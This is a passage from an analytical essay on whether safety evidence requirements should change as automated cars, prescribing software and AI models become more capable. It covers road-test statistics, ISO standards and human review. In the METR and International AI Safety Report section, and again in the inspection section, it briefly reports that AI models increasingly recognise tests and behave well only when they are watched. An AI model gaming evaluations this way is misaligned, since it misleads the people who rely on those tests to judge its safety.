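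So the statistical burden grows only if the target tightens or the developer has to rule out rarer and worse failures. The target can tighten even if regulators do nothing, because human driving is getting safer. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Regulators might also set a stricter target for a larger fleet, to limit the total harm from any fault in it.

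Running more cars doesn't add trials for faults that stop the whole fleet at once. A city that wanted 95% confidence that such faults happen less than once in ten years would therefore need 30 years without one.

Better performance also makes it harder to estimate a car's own death rate. A developer must observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20%, so a car ten times safer than human drivers would need to drive 88 billion miles. A city would need a similar estimate to predict how many people a much larger fleet would kill, though not to decide whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

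### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have reliability targets so strict that no practical amount of testing could confirm them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of control software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is stricter than aviation's usual target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

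Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough to be practical. The remaining bugs are the ones that rarely cause a failure, so each takes longer to find than the one before. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

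Redundancy does not solve the problem either. A vote among several separately written programs could be far more reliable than any one of them if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, a tester could meet the same target in 16 days. Prescribing software may be closer to this case than to flight control, because its developer could run it on millions of old prescriptions. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli expected would often take longer than producing it.

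Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Developers may be unable to achieve the required reliability, but more often they cannot demonstrate it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

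Measurement is still useful despite these limits. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) showed that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require quantification because it is impractical in many other cases. Ashmore therefore warned that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

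### What developers know before the test

The rule of three leaves out everything a developer knows about a car before its first mile. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) offers a way to include some of that knowledge. The developer chooses an engineering goal, ε, and states how confident it is that the car already meets the goal. This prior confidence, θ, might come from simulations or from verifying the car's safety subsystems, and it has to be high enough to justify testing on public roads.

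An ordinary Bayesian calculation would also need a probability for every other possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference fills in the missing probabilities in whichever way gives the least confidence in the final claim.

When the target p is looser than the goal and the test has no failures, this worst case is easy to find. A car that meets the goal only just meets it, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good car. A car that misses the goal has a failure rate only just above p, which makes a clean record as likely as possible for a bad one. After n clean miles, the odds that the car meets the target are then

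θ ÷ (1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n)

If the target is the human death rate and the goal is a tenth of it, a developer with 90% prior confidence needs about 76 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. With 50% prior confidence the developer needs 300 million miles, and with 10% it needs 524 million, so weak prior evidence raises the requirement above the rule of three's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also compares 10% and 90% prior confidence, for a different failure rate, and suggests that fairly high prior confidence could make the necessary testing feasible.

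A single death would undo the saving. If the safest feasible car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, one death raises the required distance from 76 million to about 500 million miles. After a death, the worst case would be that a good car is as safe as current technology allows, because a death is least likely in such a car and so would count most heavily against the claim.

If the target and the goal both become ten times stricter, 76 million clean miles add almost no confidence. A developer who wants to finish with 95% confidence has to start with 94.6%, so nearly all of the assurance must come from design, simulation and verification. One of the researchers behind the method, quoted in the December 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, thought that reasoning from prior confidence was more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's approach, but wrote that "strong claims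 remain hard to prove".

The weak point is θ, which depends partly on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably play a part, since people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. But a developer that claims a θ of 90% when its evidence supports only 50% cuts the road test it needs to about a quarter of the length, which is a good reason to have someone independent review the number.

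### Changes that weaken old evidence

Both methods assume that the car on the road next year will behave like the car in the test. Software updates make this doubtful. If a developer is 95% confident that its car meets a target, and an update has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that makes the car miss it, the developer's confidence falls to about 86%. After four such updates, it is about 62%. The developer can regain some of that confidence by showing that an update affects only a small part of the software, or by testing the new version, but it can't simply add the new miles to the old ones.

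New operating conditions cause a similar problem. When Peter Bishop suggested that 100 cars could drive enough miles in a year to support a claim about crashes, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to face "the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but only one million of them in snow, the upper bound on its death rate in snow is about 3 per million miles, or 275 times the overall human rate. Expanding into a snowy city would therefore require other evidence.

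Miles can also be too similar to count separately. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where assessors doubt that successive miles are independent trials. A developer who repeats the same easy route may have far less evidence than its mileage suggests.

### Tests that capable models outgrow

With general-purpose AI models, greater capability can make each test result less informative, because once models pass nearly everything in a test, a slightly better model and a much better one get almost the same score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable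 with its current tasks.

Harder tests are expensive to make. METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take a human at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that the rate of improvement hardly depends on errors in the human times. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

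Succeeding half the time is also far below what most safety claims require. By the rule of three, a model would have to pass about 300 tasks in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability, and METR's whole suite from January has fewer tasks than that. METR explains that measuring reliability at this level would take many more tasks, and that broken tasks would affect the results much more. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time.

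METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations, which METR's staff scored. The staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

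Human graders could still judge these answers, but may not be able to for much longer. Like Bainbridge's operators, they would then be supervising a machine that makes better decisions than they do. The problem is smaller in mathematics and coding, where software can often check an answer however clever it is. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

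*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This undermines the rule of three, which assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, then only 300 of 3,000 clean results are informative about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. A tester who doesn't know how often the model recognises tests cannot make this correction.

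This argument for rising requirements is more direct than those based on autonomy or reach, because the evidence can get worse even if the model's job and users stay the same. But it applies to far fewer systems. Software that finds growths in the bowel doesn't start recognising when it is being tested as it gets more accurate, and its developer can still check its answers against biopsy results.

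### When a system becomes able to cause harm

Some safety cases rest on a system being unable to cause the harm. A light delivery robot that moves at walking pace can't hit anyone hard, so its maker can base much of the safety case on its weight and top speed. If the maker raises the top speed to 30 miles per hour, that argument no longer works, and the maker has to show that the robot notices people and stops in time.

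Likewise, if an AI model lacks an ability that a harm requires, it can't cause that harm, whatever its users ask for and however badly its safeguards work. A developer can make this argument with fairly simple tests, such as ones showing that the model fails easier tasks that the harmful one depends on.

The argument no longer holds once the developer can't show that the model lacks the ability, which may happen before anyone has shown that the model has it. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

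The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop the model from causing harm, or that the model will not cause harm even when it could. Both arguments need more evidence than the old one. If people make a million harmful requests a year and the developer wants to show that fewer than one a year succeeds, it needs three million representative attempts without a success, by the rule of three. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random, and they will repeat whatever works. An argument that the model would not cause harm depends on the model behaving the same way in real use as in tests, which is hard to show if it can tell the two apart.

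An inability argument can also stop holding after release. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power when it answers. A developer that relies on an inability argument therefore has to repeat its tests when it applies such techniques, even if the underlying model is the same.

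This need not happen at human parity. A model might help a novice do something dangerous while knowing much less than an expert, so its developer could need a harder safety argument well before the model matches the expert. The ability to cause other harms might appear only far above human level. A rule that relaxed requirements at parity would weaken them just as the developer was about to need stronger evidence.

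## The case for lighter requirements after parity

While a regulator waits for more evidence, people keep dying in crashes with human drivers. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many deaths such a delay could cause. They compared a policy that lets consumers buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

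Kalra and Groves's model adds up road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. The totals depend on how fast people replace their cars, how fast automated cars improve, how much extra driving they cause, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves ran the model with 500 combinations of these assumptions. In the long term, waiting to introduce automated cars never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

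RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and do 80% of American driving 40 years after launch. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, so the cars do 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

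Early release does so well partly because cars in the model improve by driving, so a ban delays their improvement as well as their use. Waiting would do about as well only if cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. It looks more plausible now, because Waymo achieved its large reduction in serious-injury crashes with its own fleets in a limited number of cities. The data is self-reported, as the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) points out, and it is weak evidence about deaths, which are what RAND modelled. Still, a developer can apparently improve its cars a great deal before selling them to everyone.

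Waymo's progress also strengthens the argument against delay in one respect. Holding back a car that is 90% safer than humans leads to nine times as many avoidable deaths per mile of driving as holding back one that is 10% safer. So the harm from waiting rises with capability, as does the value of better evidence. That affects when to collect the evidence but doesn't reduce how much is worth having.

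The RAND study also concerns the acceptance criterion rather than rigour. Its regulators choose between allowing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting for ones that are 90% safer, and the model assumes they can tell which kind of car they have. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing from deaths alone that a car is 10% safer would take about 51 billion miles. A fleet of 20,000 cars driving ten hours a day at 25 miles per hour would need 28 years to drive that far. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator following the permissive policy would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as crash rates, simulations and the developer's safety case.

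### If an early failure slows adoption

Kalra did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver, and thought the best policy was "probably somewhere in between". A crash involving even a fairly safe automated car could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, which Kalra thought might lead to the most deaths of all.

The two scenarios allow a rough calculation. Suppose early release saves 1.1 million lives, or none if a backlash ends the technology, while waiting saves 580,000 for certain. Early release then saves more lives on average if the chance of a backlash is below 47%. That threshold would be higher if a backlash only postponed adoption, or if waiting also carried some risk of a backlash.

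But by the same numbers, it is worth spending some time trying to prevent a backlash. The 20-year wait leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 a year if they are spread evenly. A year of extra assurance would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the chance of a total backlash by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year of testing would do that, though it seems more likely for a first release than for a fleet that has already driven 100 million miles.

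Opinion polls have recorded backlashes against automated cars. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites surveys in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Observers linked the rise partly to fatal crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's systems. In a recent survey quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute, the figure for US drivers was still 61%. Waymo has expanded despite this fear, so a backlash is probably much more likely to slow the technology than to end it.

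### Whether machines face a double standard

Nobody requires a new human driver to drive 275 million miles without a death. Doctors and judges also make serious decisions that they can't fully explain. If society accepts this from people, demanding more from a machine that performs at least as well may seem unfair and wasteful.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues apply this argument to transparency. They value transparency but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. They review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque, and argue that AI is not much worse in some respects and better in others.

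Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument in order to reject it. It has two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

The second premise seems weak even if the first is true. People may tolerate opaque human judgement only because nobody can do much about it. If a developer can make a machine easier to inspect at a modest cost, the difficulty of inspecting humans is a weak reason to refuse. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

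The argument extends naturally from transparency to safety evidence, but there it faces another problem. An examiner can learn a lot about a human from a short driving test because the examiner already knows a lot about humans. Someone who can park and merge can almost certainly also recognise a child, and doesn't want to die. A machine that passes the same test may lack abilities that nobody thought to test because every human driver has them. To be equally confident in both, the examiner needs more evidence about the machine.

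Assurance for people also goes beyond the driving test. Drivers can lose their licences, pay higher insurance premiums or go to prison, and doctors train for years under supervision. And a software fault can affect a whole fleet, which no single bad driver can do.

These replies don't justify every demand. The double-standard objection is right when a clinic uses a fixed program for a narrow task and a regulator asks for a kind of explanation that no doctor could give and no patient would benefit from. It is also right about people who want automated cars never to crash.

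### How much safer the public wants automated cars to be

Many people do want a higher standard for machines. In Liu, Wang and Vincent's *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, interviewers in China and South Korea asked people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants judged human-driven cars and others self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for the same share of people to accept the risk of death. In a follow-up, Korean participants found the risk of a self-driving taxi about as acceptable as that of a human-driven one when the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, although it still frightened them more.

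Shariff and colleagues asked Americans how safe a car or driver would have to be before they accepted a ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. Most people also overrated their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seemed less safe than driving themselves.

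A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that overconfidence causes the high demands on automated cars. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then placed themselves around the 61st percentile of drivers instead of the 73rd and accepted human drivers who were less safe, but their demands on automated cars did not measurably change.

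British people seem to demand more safety from an automated car they would ride in themselves than from a national policy of widespread adoption. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a survey of 1,000 people in December 2024. About 37% would use an automated car as safe as a competent and careful human driver, 57% would use one that was slightly safer, and three in four would use one that was much safer. But when the same research group, DG Cities, asked about widespread adoption, a cut of just 5% in deaths and serious injuries raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters, according to Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases*.

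Such preferences are a poor basis for a numerical rule. A car four times as safe as a human driver has 75% fewer deaths, so a rule based on the Asian surveys would match one of the stricter policies that did badly in RAND's model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they don't intend their findings for immediate regulatory use. Their participants also rejected the risks of ordinary driving, so a regulator who took their answers literally would have to ban human drivers too. The risk from human-driven cars that half the Korean participants would accept was about an eighth of the actual risk, and for the Chinese participants it was about a ninetieth.

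People who distrust automated cars can decline to ride in them, which weakens their case for stopping others. Pedestrians and cyclists can't opt out of sharing the road with these cars, so their views should probably count for more. But *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reports that pedestrians and cyclists in a study by Hulse and colleagues viewed automated cars more favourably than drivers did.

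The evidence and supervision that people want are a better guide. British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops in which 84 people discussed this standard. Participants accepted it only once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They distrusted information from manufacturers, trusted independent certification and real-world results most, and expected officials to keep enforcing the standard after approval. One feared that companies would start well but that things would then get "diluted over the years".

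Unlike a demand for cars to be five times as safe, these requests rest on a reason that others can check. A manufacturer has an interest in judging its own product safe, whether or not the public is anxious. A good record also doesn't seem to win trust on its own. Zhang and Steinbach, in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, while Waymo was building its record.

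### When a human reviewer makes results worse

Some safety requirements can reduce safety. The most familiar one is that a person must approve the machine's decisions. If the machine decides better than the person, the person may introduce more errors than they correct.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

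Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the pattern. The AI alone was 73% accurate at both. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators of automated plants.

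The invented prescribing software shows how improvement changes the balance. Suppose a wrong correction does as much harm as an error the pharmacist misses. A check helps only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

where p and c are the error rate and catch rate as before, and w is the share of correct outputs that the pharmacists change to wrong ones. Version one has a 4% error rate and a 90% catch rate, so its pharmacists do more good than harm unless they spoil more than one correct prescription in 27. For version two, with a 1% error rate and a 40% catch rate, the limit is about one in 250.

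Clinical trials give this argument some support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. A better procedure narrowed the gap in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 82% or 85% with this procedure, depending on which went first, and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

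In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 physicians on cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Physicians with AI did better than those without, but worse than many AI systems alone. When they used the model, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all its useful suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the AI. So the physicians had something to contribute that would be lost under a rule that simply removed them.

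People may also get better at working with AI through practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It also found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out.

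A high average doesn't show that the AI is better at every kind of case, either. The model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases. A hospital using such a model might let it handle routine patients alone and keep a doctor for the difficult ones, if staff could tell them apart in advance.

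Removing the reviewer, even where it is right, is a reason for more assurance of the software. If the hospitals remove the pharmacists who check version two's work, nobody catches its errors, and each additional percentage point of error harms 2,000 patients a year instead of 1,200. Evidence about the error rate therefore becomes two-thirds more valuable. The hospitals also lose the people who would have noticed and reported a new kind of mistake.

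The AI systems that beat doctors on average can still be dangerous. Wu and colleagues found that following their advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the systems left out something important. Doing nothing would have been worse, with severe harm possible in 37% of cases. A second AI might replace some of the lost checking. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work or the work of another model from the same company, probably because their errors overlapped less. But a hospital would have to test this kind of review too, and some combinations in the study made the results worse.

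### Trust earned through a good record

A hospital that stops reviewing every prescription can still check a random sample. Factories have long inspected goods this way and have formal rules for when a good record justifies less inspection. The main international standard, ISO 2859-1, sets out normal, tightened and reduced inspection.

Suppose a factory receives parts in batches of 2,000 and has set an acceptable quality level of 1% defective. Under normal inspection, it tests 125 parts from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. If each of ten batches in a row has no more than two defective parts in its sample, the factory may switch to reduced inspection and test only 50 parts per batch. A single rejected batch brings back normal inspection.

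If the factory rejects two out of five successive batches under normal inspection, it has to switch to tightened inspection. It still tests 125 parts but now accepts the batch only if no more than two are defective. It returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. If it rejects a total of five batches under tightened inspection, it stops accepting parts on this basis until the supplier has fixed the problem.

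Reduced inspection is the best model for the idea that a system's record can justify lighter requirements. Fifty good parts are weak evidence on their own, because by the rule of three the defect rate could still be as high as 6%. Earlier batches supply the rest of the evidence, but only if the same process made them. The standard therefore allows reduced inspection only while production is steady, and requires a return to normal inspection if it becomes irregular. The acceptable defect rate also depends on how the part will be used, so any number of good batches of bolts for garden furniture wouldn't justify using those bolts in an aircraft.

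An AI system meets these conditions when its developer leaves the software unchanged, its users keep giving it the same kinds of cases and checking it in the same way, and inspectors can recognise its errors. Software that reads one type of scan in one group of hospitals might qualify for years. A model does not qualify if its supplier updates it without notice or if it behaves better when it detects an inspection. Driverless cars are in between, because some updates change their software more than others.

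Owners, though, often cite a good record when they ask to enter a new city, add a new task or remove a reviewer, and each of these changes the conditions under which the system earned the record. Under the factory's rules, such a change would be a reason to return to normal inspection. Repeated failures would be a reason to tighten inspection, so Waymo's cars would face closer inspection around school buses, however good their overall crash record.

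If the hospital group used version two for a year with the same software, patients and role for pharmacists, and its random checks found very few errors, it could reasonably check two-fifths as many prescriptions the next year. It should go back to the full sample when the developer releases version three, even if version three scores better in every test.

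## Requirements by automation level in automated driving

Rules for automated driving already require more evidence as the human driver's role shrinks. A company has to prove far more about a car that drives itself than about one that helps an attentive driver stay in lane. But the requirements don't rise when a car drives better, and the main international rules set the same safety level, human parity, for every self-driving car.

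### Levels describe who does the driving

Most of these rules use a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its six levels divide the work of driving between the system and a human.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times and takes over at once if needed |
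| 3 | All the driving in some conditions | Need not watch the road, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | All the driving in some conditions | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | All the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

SAE International explains in a presentation that the levels sort technology by function and clarify the driver's role. They don't measure safety or skill. A shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace can be Level 4 if it never needs a human to take over. A system that can drive on almost every road is only Level 2 if its driver has to watch it. So the scale measures autonomy, and a manufacturer can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by leaving the driver in charge.

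For safety engineers, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the most important, because at Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road.

### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for preventing harm from faulty electronics. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a rating from A to D, determines how rigorously a company must develop and check a function. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the rating procedure and applies it to different levels of automation.

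Engineers first list what could go wrong with a function and the driving situations in which it could happen. They then rate each combination for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, which would be simple at C1 and difficult or impossible at C3.

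The engineers then look up the rating in a table. If none of the three classes is zero, the rating depends only on the sum of the class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough. The hazard gets the highest rating it reaches in any situation.

Suppose a steering function cuts out on a motorway. The crash could kill someone (S3), and cars spend a lot of time on motorways (E4), so severity and exposure add up to 7. If the driver can easily correct the car's course (C1), the rating is B. If it takes more effort but most drivers would manage (C2), it is C. If nobody can react in time (C3), it is D. The fault and the potential crash are the same in all three cases, and only the driver's ability to prevent the crash differs.

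For hazards caused by random hardware failures, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one per 100 million hours at ASIL D, which is ten times stricter than at ASIL B or C.

ISO 26262 omits two things that matter for whether requirements should rise with capability. Exposure describes the situations a car gets into, and nothing in the rating depends on how many cars have the function, so a fault in 20,000 cars gets the same rating as a fault in 20. The standard also covers only malfunctions. If Waymo's software ran exactly as its developers wrote it when the cars passed stopped school buses, the standard would not cover the problem, however dangerous it was.

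### Lane centering with and without an attentive driver

Brewer and colleagues at a US government research centre did the analysis for the road safety regulator NHTSA between 2014 and 2017. They studied a generic lane-centering system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane, in 48 driving situations. Their ratings are one team's judgement about the technology of that time and were never official requirements, but they show clearly how an ASIL changes as the driver's role shrinks.

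The team split Level 2 into two cases. A Level 2 driver is by definition always ready to take over, but the team had seen reports of drivers who weren't. It treated their inattention as misuse that a manufacturer should foresee.

| What goes wrong | Level 1 | Level 2, driver attentive | Level 2, driver inattentive | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centering cuts out unexpectedly | B | B | D | D |
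| It steers too little and the car leaves the lane | B | B | D | D |
| It steers too much and pushes the car out of the lane | D | D | D | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | B | D | D, if a human can take over |
| It interferes with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

Four of the five hazards rise from a B rating to a D when the driver stops paying attention. The fifth, excessive steering, is rated D even at Level 1. The team assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheels, so even an attentive driver might not be able to correct it in time.

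The team had some evidence that an inattentive driver is a poor backup. In simulator experiments, drivers who had used automation for less than an hour took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels another 25 to 47 metres in that time. Other studies suggested that drivers could take about ten seconds to return their attention to the road, during which the car would travel more than 300 metres.

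The lane-centering systems of the time were too unreliable to make many drivers complacent. Brewer and colleagues cite a magazine test in which the systems in several luxury cars switched themselves off at least once a mile on average. The team expected complacency to become a problem once drivers rarely had to intervene. If they were right, improving a Level 2 system can cause drivers to stop watching and so raise the rating of its hazards from B to D, even though it remains at Level 2. This can happen long before the system drives as well as a human, which supports the idea that assurance should rise with capability.

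The ASIL scale stops at D, though, so the rating cannot rise further once engineers assume that nobody can take over. A Level 4 car that matches human drivers gets the same D as one that crashes a tenth as often. The scale therefore reflects the loss of human backup but not skill beyond parity.

Hardware requirements can still rise after the rating reaches D. Brewer and colleagues distinguish a fail-safe system, which detects a fault and switches to a safe state, from a fail-operational one, which keeps steering after its first fault. A fail-safe system is generally enough when the driver is attentive, since the safe state may be to hand back the wheel. At Level 3, the team thought a fail-safe controller with backup steering hardware was generally suitable, because it could keep planning a path for long enough to let the driver resume control. At Levels 4 and 5, they thought only full fail-operational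 designs with duplicate components of the same type were generally suitable, and said any other design would need detailed analysis.

### Parts designed for a car with a driver

Human backup also affects the ratings of parts that have nothing to do with automation. The 2018 analysis gave a B to unexpected loss of electric power steering assistance, which still lets the driver turn the wheels by hand. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so the same failure could mean a complete loss of steering. The analysis gave that hazard a D in cars that steer electronically.

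Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that developers can easily miss such assumptions. A company that adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary car may point out that the car already complies with ISO 26262, but the manufacturer could have justified low ratings for many parts by counting on the driver. Koopman and colleagues list things drivers do that no one wrote into a specification, such as pressing much harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, and steering to a stop by starlight when the headlights go out at speed.

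The self-driving system takes over all of these jobs, and its developers may not have access to the analysis that identifies them. Koopman and colleagues recommend that developers do their own failure analysis of the underlying car and assume that any defect already reported in similar production cars could occur in theirs.

Manufacturers of parts that contribute nothing to automation have the opposite complaint. Shah and Ibarra (2025) argue in *Controllability and Driving Automation* that the standard sets excessive requirements for these parts, which work and fail in the same way whether or not the car drives itself. When no human can intervene, engineers must either assume that every failure is uncontrollable or use another method and give up conformity with the standard. This makes development more expensive and parts harder to reuse.

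These positions are compatible. The part fails in the same way, as Shah and Ibarra say, but there is no longer a driver to deal with the failure, as Koopman and colleagues say. The outcome depends on whether the software can deal with it instead. ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of people's timely reactions, so software is hard to credit for controlling a failure, even if it handles a burst tyre better than any human. Shah and Ibarra want to update the definition but acknowledge that a careless change could introduce new risks.

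An updated definition could let greater capability reduce a requirement. If a developer proved that its software could steer safely after a tyre burst, the parts involved would need less rigorous development. But the developer would need strong evidence about the software, because lives would depend on it. The total assurance work might not fall much, although the developer could do it once for the software instead of repeating it for dozens of parts.

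### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. It held two votes because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries such as Japan and the members of the EU, which approve cars before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has essentially the same content and is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to put into law.

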